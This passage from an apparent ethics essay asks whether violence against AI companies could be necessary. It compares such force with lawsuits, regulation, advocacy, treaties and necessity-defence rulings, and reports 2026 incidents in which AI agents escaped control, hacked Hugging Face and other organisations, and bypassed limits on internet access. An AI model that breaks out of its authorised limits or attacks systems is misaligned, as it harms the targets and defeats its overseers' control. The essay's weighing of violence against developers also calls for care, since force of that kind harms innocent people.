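The same reasoning covers means that others are already pursuing. A bystander may not shoot a gunman whom officers are about to restrain. Doing nothing is also an option, and its likely outcome depends on what other people will do. In November 2026 four organisations, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and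 alleges that companies went on to investigate thousands of similar events. A person in another country who has never heard of the plaintiffs still benefits from whatever chance they have of winning, and he would have to ask whether an attack would reduce that chance.

### Compensation and persuasion

A lawsuit for damages usually comes after the harm. If a man is about to stab someone, the victim's right to sue him later isn't an alternative to stopping him, because it won't prevent the stabbing. Compensation can matter when the threatened harm is small. If a neighbour is about to break a window and will certainly pay for it, most of the loss is temporary, and only mild force could be proportionate to what remains. But a right to damages would be worthless to the victims of human extinction, because nobody could compensate them.

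Legal action over past harm can still prevent future harm. Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to avoid them, although liability gives them less reason to avoid a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it, or one that would leave nobody to sue. Courts can also issue injunctions, which order someone to do something or stop doing it, and the four organisations are asking for one. An injunction against an AI company could avert a threat just as a law could, so trying to win one counts as an alternative, however unlikely it is to succeed.

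Persuading the person who poses the threat is an odd alternative, because the victim has to ask for something he is already owed. But asking is usually easy. If the jealous attacker is still across the street, his victim should shout a warning before shooting, because a warning that works saves a life. Once the attacker is within reach, talking would take time the victim doesn't have and would probably fail.

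AI developers are much better candidates for persuasion than the attacker, because they have published their reasons for what they do and critics can answer those reasons. Many insiders also share at least part of the worry. More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI laboratories signed a letter warning of a "real risk" that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them, according to the International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Persuasion still fails often. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a meeting with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave up after 30 days without a response, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. His failure to get a meeting is some evidence about that tactic, but very little evidence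 about whether developers, their employees or their investors can be persuaded.

An alternative also has to be something the defender can do. The jealous attacker could stop at any moment, but if that counted as an alternative for his victim, nobody would ever be permitted to use force in self-defence, since every attacker could change his mind. The victim's alternative is to try to talk him out of it, and its value depends on the chance that this will work.

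### What courts have counted as an alternative

Criminal courts face the same problem when a defendant pleads the necessity defence, the claim that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. In the classic examples, a person lost in the woods takes food from a cabin, or someone destroys a house to stop a fire from spreading. The plea differs from self-defence because the person who loses the food or the house usually posed no threat. It resembles a lesser-evil justification, and courts have traditionally rejected it for murder. In these cases, judges have had to say what makes a lawful alternative good enough.

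The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading American statement in *United States v. Bailey* (1980). In August 1976 four prisoners escaped from the District of Columbia jail and stayed at large for between one month and three and a half months. Three were tried together and gave evidence of beatings, death threats, fires that guards left to burn, and poor medical care for one man's epilepsy. The trial judge told the jury to disregard the jail conditions because the men hadn't turned themselves in after escaping.

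The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that a plea of duress or necessity fails if the defendant had a "reasonable, legal alternative to violating the law", meaning a chance to avoid both the crime and the threatened harm. In one case it cited, a man who acted under a threat to kill his relatives lost his defence because he could have contacted the police. In another, prisoners had to take complaints about their treatment to officials or the courts.

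The justices held that even a prisoner who had to escape must make a genuine effort to surrender once the danger has passed. They never decided whether the men were justified in leaving the jail. One of the men testified that he had called the FBI three times, and that an agent had promised not to harm him but couldn't promise to keep him out of the same jail. The trial judge didn't consider this enough. The ruling implies that a person's alternatives can change while he is breaking the law, and that he must take a lawful one when it appears. A moral version of the rule would apply to anyone who decided years ago that lawful action against AI companies was useless.

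Courts don't normally treat every conceivable lawful act as an alternative, because the alternative must be reasonable. The Court said that a prisoner who flees a burning jail may well have a defence, and quoted an old line that "he is not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt". He could have waited for a guard to unlock his cell, but that wasn't a reasonable option. The Justice Department's *Defenses -- Duress*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors, similarly refers to a "reasonable and viable alternative".

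### Protesters and the power of Congress

Courts have been much stricter with political protesters. In December 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed simulated blood on the counters, walls and carpet. Three of them appealed against their convictions, arguing that the judge should have let them plead that the protest was necessary to prevent further bloodshed. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected the argument and ruled out the defence for a class of protests.

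The court said a defendant must show that he chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected his conduct to avert that harm, and had no legal alternative. The trial judge had found the evidence weak on imminence, on whether the protest would do any good, and on alternatives. The appeals court could have decided the case on those grounds, but it went further and held that nobody can meet the requirements in a case of "indirect civil disobedience", where people break a law they don't object to in order to protest against something else. Obstructing a tax office in protest over El Salvador was indirect, unlike sitting in at a segregated lunch counter, where the protesters were challenging the rule that kept them out.

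The judges gave three reasons. First, the existence of a policy that Congress has validly adopted isn't a legal harm. Second, an indirect protest is unlikely to avert anything by itself, because Congress would still have to change its mind. (An attack on an AI developer would face the same problem.) Third, protesters always have a legal alternative, because Congress can always act and people can always petition it, "regardless of the likelihood of the plea's success". The judges knew that the prisoner in the burning jail is treated differently, and said that in political cases the mere possibility of congressional action is enough to make petitioning reasonable.

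An earlier protester argued that lobbying Congress over a missile programme was futile. The Ninth Circuit answered that he was much like anyone whose passionate beliefs the majority rejects. In *United States v. Kroncke* (1972), an opponent of the Vietnam War made a stronger version of the argument, saying that his act was reasonable because political leaders were ignoring the will of the majority. The federal appeals court in that case also refused to accept necessity as a defence for people trying to change government policy.

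Inforrm (2024), a blog on media law, reported that Court of Appeal decisions over the previous five years had removed the protection of necessity defences in English protest cases.

### The Washington climate cases

State courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on state crimes, and courts in Washington state have taken a different approach. In 2016 Ken Ward, a climate activist, entered a pipeline company's site and cut off the flow of oil. The trial judge refused to let him plead necessity. The first jury couldn't agree, and a second convicted him of burglary.

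In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because Ward should have been allowed to put the necessity defence to the jury. Washington's version of the defence requires, among other things, that the defendant had no reasonable legal alternative. A defendant can support that claim by showing that he tried the alternative, that he had no time to try it, or that a history of failed attempts had shown it to be futile. Ward had campaigned on environmental problems for decades and said that lawful efforts had failed. The court thought this was enough to let the jury consider the defence.

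George Taylor, a Lutheran minister, blocked a railway line in Spokane in 2016 to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. The trial judge ruled that he could plead necessity, but the prosecution got that ruling overturned, and an appeals court agreed with the prosecution, reasoning that people always have reasonable legal alternatives to breaking a constitutional law. In 2021 the state Supreme Court sided with Taylor. It considered whether the lawful alternatives could be effective, not just whether they existed, and found that his evidence of their failure raised a question for the jury.

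By letting the jury hear the defence, both rulings found only that a reasonable juror could accept it, not that the protest was justified. Both cases involved interference with property and no violence against anyone, so the harm to be justified was far smaller than it would be in an attack on a person.

### The Stop AI prosecutions

Stop AI members have made the same plea over the risk from AI. On 22 February 2025, a group of them chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Levy (2025), reporting for the San Francisco radio station KALW, described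 a November hearing for three members that ended in another postponement.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first to stand trial. Before the trial, Gazetteer SF reported that her lawyer would argue necessity. The defence subpoenaed Sam Altman, apparently to testify about the dangers of AI, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her.

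The jury found her guilty on all four charges in June 2026, and the court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven. Her lawyer said the judge dismissed, on free-speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

The International Business Times UK reported that jurors rejected the plea of necessity, and the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) said they weren't convinced that her fears justified breaking the law. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and a sympathiser who spoke at Stop AI's press conference before the trial, also said the jury had rejected her "necessity defence", as quoted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. If these accounts are right, the judge probably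 let jurors consider the defence, as the Washington courts would have done. The prosecutor's announcement of the verdict doesn't mention the defence.

A guilty verdict doesn't come with reasons, so nobody can tell which part of the necessity plea failed. California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires, among other things, an emergency and no adequate legal alternative. Jurors could have accepted that advanced AI is dangerous and still convicted the defendant, because locking one door for a few hours would not make AI safer or because she could have protested a few feet away. They might also have doubted the danger. People who cite the verdict as a finding that AI isn't an emergency, or that lawful means are adequate, are guessing at the jury's reasons.

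Kaufmyn's plans after the trial bear on whether lawful alternatives were available. She told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning its attention from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall, "because, really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies". If she plans to lobby legislators, she evidently thinks that lobbying has some chance of working, though she could consistently believe that blockades also help to make legislators act.

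### Could a legislature always act?

The argument in *Schoon* seems to settle the moral question as well. On that argument, a legislature could always restrict AI, and people could always ask it to, so a lawful alternative always exists and private force is never necessary.

In law, the argument binds only federal courts in the western states, and only when defendants break one law to protest another law or policy. The court left open the possibility that lawful alternatives might be unavailable in cases of direct civil disobedience, such as when protesters physically block the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city ordinance requires in the water supply. A blockade of an AI company fits neither category well. It looks indirect because the protesters don't object to trespass law, but they are obstructing the company whose work they fear. However, no law orders the company to build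 AI, and blocking an entrance for part of a day doesn't prevent a specific harm as stopping the delivery would.

Much of the court's reasoning for the rule also concerned the role of judges. The judges didn't want trials to turn into debates about foreign policy, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. They worried that protesters would break the law in the false hope of an acquittal, and that stretching the defence for political cases would distort it in ordinary ones. These are good reasons for a court to stop asking whether Congress is likely to act, but they don't make it any more likely to do so. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez, who agreed with the result, doubted that the defence rests on weighing costs and benefits alone. He preferred not to rule out such pleas in principle, though he expected them to keep failing.

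As a moral claim, "a legislature could always act" has the same flaw as "the attacker could always stop", because it describes what somebody else could do. The defender can petition, campaign or vote, and the value of that option depends on the chance that it will help. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the victim's death counts as 100 units of harm and the attacker's as 30. Shooting the attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim, while pleading with him does no harm and has a 0.01 chance. Compared with pleading, shooting inflicts 30 more units of expected harm and averts 89 more, so it is necessary even though an alternative exists. Pleading would make the shooting unnecessary only if it had at least a 0.6 chance of working.

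The moral condition therefore requires more than a bare possibility that lawful means will work, and an opponent of violence who relies on *Schoon* alone hasn't shown that they are good enough. But force against AI developers isn't necessary just because lawful means look weak, since force may also be unlikely to work. If the victim's shot had only a 0.2 chance of saving him, it would inflict 30 units of harm to avert an expected 20, and doing nothing would be better.

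The court's worry about private judgment does apply to morality too. It quoted another court, which thought that tolerating crimes based on each person's moral convictions would lead to anarchy. Many people are sure that some policy will cause mass death, but they disagree about which one. If each could decide for himself that politics had failed, opponents of abortion, vaccines, nuclear power and AI would all claim the same permission. Requiring a belief to be reasonable excludes some of them, but people are bad at judging whether their own despair is reasonable. This is a reason to distrust anyone's conclusion, including one's own, that no alternative is left, especially when the planned act is violent and can't be undone.

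The test in *Ward* is a better guide to the moral question because it depends on what a person has tried and what happened. But decades of failure are good evidence of future failure only if conditions stay much the same, and public concern about AI has changed a great deal in a short time. The test also leaves out whether breaking the law would work better. A person who has never tried lawful means can point to other people's failures, but only if he also counts their successes.

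## The lawful means open against AI risk and what they have achieved

Nobody can measure how much a law or lawsuit has lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe. It is easier to check whether it has changed what companies do or given somebody the power to stop them. By December 2026, governments were using new powers to investigate AI companies, and companies had paused some of their own work. But none of the main lawsuits or investigations had yet led to an order that stopped anyone from developing a model.

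### Regulation

A law can lower the risk by banning the most dangerous kinds of development, or by making companies test their models and report accidents. It also binds competitors, which matters because companies often defend their pace by saying a rival would overtake them if they slowed down. Anyone can lobby a legislature to pass such a law.

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, but the European Commission could not fine them for the first year, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model before its release, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported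 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked real organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The Commission received their answers on 24 November and had fined neither company, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings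 that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these hacks. The Act exempts some research, and the hacks happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the Act covered only models on the market, the EU would often step in too late, because a model that can escape its developer's control might do so before anyone offers it for sale. Even if the Act covers internal testing, the EU can keep a model out of Europe but can't directly stop an American company from training it in America.

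In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, but the duties of companies that build general-purpose models stayed in force.

The United States has relied more on its states to regulate AI. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from future models. A year later he signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious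 safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both state laws mainly require companies to disclose information. This helps because officials can't respond to an accident they never hear about. But a developer could publish an honest plan, report every incident and still build a dangerous model, just as a chemical plant could publish its safety plan and still be dangerous if no inspector had the power to close it.

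The main federal result is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, but it could still lower the risk if auditors find problems that the companies then fix. A company that ignored its auditor would risk little except its reputation.

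### Litigation and investigation

Lawsuits can lead to injunctions and damages, and can force companies to hand over internal documents that regulators and the public would otherwise not see. State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf, and private organisations sometimes can too.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and by mid-November the judge had not ruled. Eight states sued OpenAI in October. They mainly allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to the Hindustan Times, they also want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. California sued in November over the attack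 on Hugging Face.

Four organisations sued five AI developers on 12 November, asking for a freeze on the development of increasingly advanced models. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, argues that the court only has to apply existing law (Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026)). The organisations rely on California's law against unfair business practices and allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

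As evidence, the plaintiffs allege in the complaint filed by Platkin LLP that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* notes, for example, that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of disastrous outcomes.

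The suit faces serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under this law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. The judge would also have to halt work at several of the world's largest companies to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet, and might prefer to leave that decision to a legislature, as the judges in *Schoon* left foreign policy to Congress. The incidents help the plaintiffs because a court can examine past events. They might also persuade the judge to grant something smaller, such as an order requiring better security during tests.

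Suits for damages can't deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy. Under ordinary negligence law, someone harmed by an AI system has to prove that its developer neglected a precaution that would have prevented the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should instead treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for the harm however careful they were. He would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses, so that if an AI system did a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would pay for the risk of the catastrophe as well.

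Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, while a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court can charge $10 billion for each near miss, and the payments add up to the full $10 trillion. If there are only ten, each payment would have to be $1 trillion. Companies could pay only $10 billion each time, so they would bear 1 percent of the cost of the risk they create.

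Weil concedes that his proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may need to approve AI models before release, as they approve new drugs. He also warns that strict liability might drive developers to countries with weaker rules, and that it gives companies too little reason to do safety research that would benefit everyone.

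Regulators have started to consider whether AI developers should be liable for what their agents do. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. This was one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when their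 instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks.

The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits cases against companies that exaggerate how safe their products are, but it is less clear how the agency would use it against a company that openly admits its technology might kill everyone. Ferguson also belongs to a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it.

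### Advocacy

Advocacy lowers the risk indirectly by changing what voters, officials and employees want. It requires no legal training or official position, so almost anyone can start.

Public opinion already favours caution. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Results like these make it easier for politicians to support restrictions, but politicians also want to know how many people would change their vote over the issue, which these results don't measure.

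Campaigns against data centres, where companies train and run AI models, have had more tangible results. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a local permit, so a few hundred determined residents can hold one up. Data Center Watch (2025), which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents usually object to electricity bills, water use and noise, not to the risk of extinction. That gives the campaigns a much wider base, but a company can often overcome the opposition by paying for its own power or building in another county, without making its models any safer.

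Employees have influence that residents lack, because they know what happens inside the companies and the companies depend on their skills. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. An open letter in March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no pause followed. The effect of the 2026 letter is very hard to isolate because it appeared in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face.

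The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have argued that preventing small AI accidents might backfire, because people may not support a ban on advanced AI research until accidents frighten them. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a distant goal that may never come about. They also point out that companies could present an accident as a fixable technical fault, and that the worst systems might give no warning.

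Sterri and Skjelbred themselves propose mobilising workers who lose their jobs to AI. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and trade unions can organise across borders. But the plan might require advocates to tolerate or even encourage rapid automation, so that people become angry enough to demand a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious, and that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

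A lawful strategy can still do a lot of harm to innocent people, and the necessity condition counts that harm too. Anyone who compares private force with lawful means should compare it with the best of them, and lobbying for a safety law doesn't require anyone to lose a job first.

### International agreements

An agreement between the United States and China to restrict AI development would weaken an argument that opponents of regulation often make, that the danger might just move to China if only the United States imposed restrictions. Only governments can sign such an agreement, but individuals can press them to.

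When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The U.S. Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, and that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

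The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He added that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling (Interfax-Ukraine (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

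None of this limits what either country may build. A warning channel could still prevent a disaster, for instance if one government told the other that an AI system had escaped and was spreading. Talks of this kind can also come before stricter agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests the same summer, although one example proves little about AI.

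*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out what a stricter agreement would need. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would track the specialised chips needed to train frontier models, so that they could detect violations. They could then agree to a halt, possibly for decades, until researchers understood how to proceed safely.

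A government could want an Off Switch without accepting MIRI's view of the risk, since the ability to stop would be useful in any emergency. But the plan works only "if and when" the political will exists. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing it and the delay to AI's benefits among its drawbacks. Chip controls are at least familiar to governments. On 16 November the U.S. Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Washington was using that restriction to compete with China, whereas the Off Switch would need both countries to accept limits on their own chips.

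Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to act. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It holds that governments shouldn't postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Human rights law also requires states to protect the right to life, so they conclude that states must regulate the extinction risk from AI even though nobody knows how large it is.

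Lawyers dispute what the precautionary principle requires, so a government could easily reject an argument based on it, or accept the duty and claim to be meeting it already. But campaigners and courts can cite the argument, and it could help fill a gap in existing agreements. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI risks, doesn't specifically address extinction.

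#### Enforcing a treaty

Critics sometimes say that people who want an enforceable ban on advanced AI are calling for violence. In one sense they are, because all law ultimately rests on force. If a country banned the training of certain models, its police could search a company that ignored the ban, seize its computers and arrest its managers.

Force used to enforce a law is lawful when a public authority uses it under rules that everyone can know in advance, and when the people affected can challenge it in court. An officer may arrest a man for evading taxes, but a neighbour who locks him in a cellar until he pays is not enforcing tax law, even if the man owes the money. Likewise, someone who attacked an AI company because they believed a treaty ought to ban its work would not be enforcing a treaty.

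An AI treaty can provide for inspections, and its members can agree on sanctions. But the United Nations Charter generally prohibits military force against another state except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation, so signing the treaty would not by itself entitle members to attack a country that stayed outside. Not every action by a state would count as treaty enforcement, either. Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and they think that world carries a high risk of war.

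### Persuasion

A company can stop training a model as soon as its leaders decide to, so persuading them could work faster than any law. Anyone can try to persuade them, but employees, investors and large customers have more leverage.

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after finding that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

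In late September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI went further and said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

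A pause lowers the risk only if the company uses the time to make its models safer, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does. A single company's pause may also let its competitors catch up. Amodei addressed both problems in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI (2026).

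A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its safety policy, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This change contradicts the essay less than it seems to, because a company that fears losing a race has the same reason to abandon a promise to stop alone and to ask everyone to slow down together.

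Trump has not been persuaded. He has resisted calls to slow AI down because he considers it vital to American interests, so companies that want a common pace can't expect him to impose one. (Whether institutions that refuse to act still leave an alternative open is a separate problem.)

### What advocates caused and what accidents caused

The companies' own accidents explain the pauses better than campaigning does. OpenAI and Anthropic responded soon after discovering what their agents had done, with measures such as halting tests and adding safeguards. The open letter of 2023 did not follow an accident of this kind, and it produced no pause.

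Legislators and officials, with advocates pressing them, had already created the legal powers before the accidents gave regulators an urgent reason to use them. The EU passed the AI Act two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and California's law was already in force when it happened. The FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). Campaigners brought the November lawsuit, but without the hacks they would have had much less to put in front of a judge.

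For the necessity condition, a pause after an accident counts as much as a pause after a petition, but the cause affects how long the progress is likely to last. Companies that slow down out of alarm may speed up again when the alarm fades, while a regulator's powers remain until somebody repeals them. Accidents also can't help against an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it. The useful rules against such a system are those that apply before anything has gone wrong, such as the EU's power to evaluate a model before its release.

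## Comparing lawful means and force when neither is certain to work

Campaigns, lawsuits and treaties might fail to prevent an AI catastrophe, and so might an attack on an AI company. Anyone comparing them has to decide how good the lawful option must be to rule out force. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in the ethics of war, where the necessity condition takes the form of last resort, the requirement that a government go to war only if it has no adequate alternative.

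Accounts of necessity differ on what makes an alternative adequate. Some require the government to try every peaceful means before it uses force. Others require it to prefer any peaceful means with a reasonable prospect of success. A third group requires it to compare its options by how much harm each would avert and how much each would cause.

### Trying everything else first

The words "last resort" suggest that a government must try diplomacy, threats, sanctions and everything else it can think of before it may go to war. Aloyo (2015), in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, calls this reading strict last resort. The reason for it is that war foreseeably kills innocent people, and a government that could get the same result without killing them should do so.

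Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* is the best-known modern book on the ethics of war, objects that nobody could ever satisfy this test, or know that they had. "There is always something else to do," he writes. A diplomat can always propose another round of talks. The test therefore forbids every war, although most people who say war must be a last resort aren't pacifists.

Strict last resort requires a government to try every alternative before using force. Aloyo argues that rushing through them would be pointless because most take time to work, but a government that waits for each one must also wait for the hopeless ones. His example is Syria's civil war. Sanctions alone were unlikely to end Bashar al-Assad's mass atrocities soon, but strict last resort would have required other countries to try them before using force, while people went on dying.

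A milder version excuses the government from trying measures that have no chance of success. This doesn't help much because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war points out, other options nearly always have some chance.

A test that permits force only after every peaceful alternative has been tried would forbid private force against AI developers as long as there was a legislature to lobby or a court to petition. The test is a poor basis for objecting to an attack on anyone, even if opponents of violence might welcome its result here, because it would also forbid a police officer to shoot a hostage-taker while there was anything left to say to him. It can also be too lenient. Someone who has signed every petition and lost every lawsuit would meet it, but those failures don't show whether an attack would work any better.

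### Preferring any means with a reasonable prospect

The philosopher A. J. Coates requires a government to exhaust only the *effective* alternatives to war. On this view, which Aloyo calls reasonable chance last resort, the government must give each promising option enough time to work and may ignore the rest. This answers Walzer's objection that there is always something else to try, because the promising options eventually run out.

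*In Defence of Necessity* (Uniacke 2023) gives an everyday case in which someone may skip an untried alternative. Children are suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car. A rescuer can smash the window with somebody else's valuable antique war club, or try a screwdriver that may not break the toughened glass. Time is short and the screwdriver is much less reliable, so she may use the club at once. If she had a brick that would work as well, using the club would be unnecessary.

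It is hard to say how good a prospect must be to count as reasonable. Lazar's objection to fixed thresholds, that any particular figure would be arbitrary, applies here too. Suppose the threshold is 5 percent. A campaign with a 6 percent chance of success would then rule out force that was 90 percent likely to succeed, while a campaign with a 4 percent chance would not rule out force that had a 1 percent chance. Moving the threshold would only change where these mistakes occur. They arise because the test considers how likely the lawful means are to succeed but not how likely force is to succeed.

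Some philosophers do ask. Larry May requires the least violent of the *equally* effective means, time permitting, and McMahan has written that war is wrong if an equally effective peaceful means exists. Aloyo groups both with Coates, but their standard is different, and it has the opposite fault. If diplomacy were slightly less likely to work than war, it would not rule out war under this standard, however many lives it would spare. (McMahan's trade-off method, which he published later, avoids this by letting a defender accept slightly worse odds to spare other people.)

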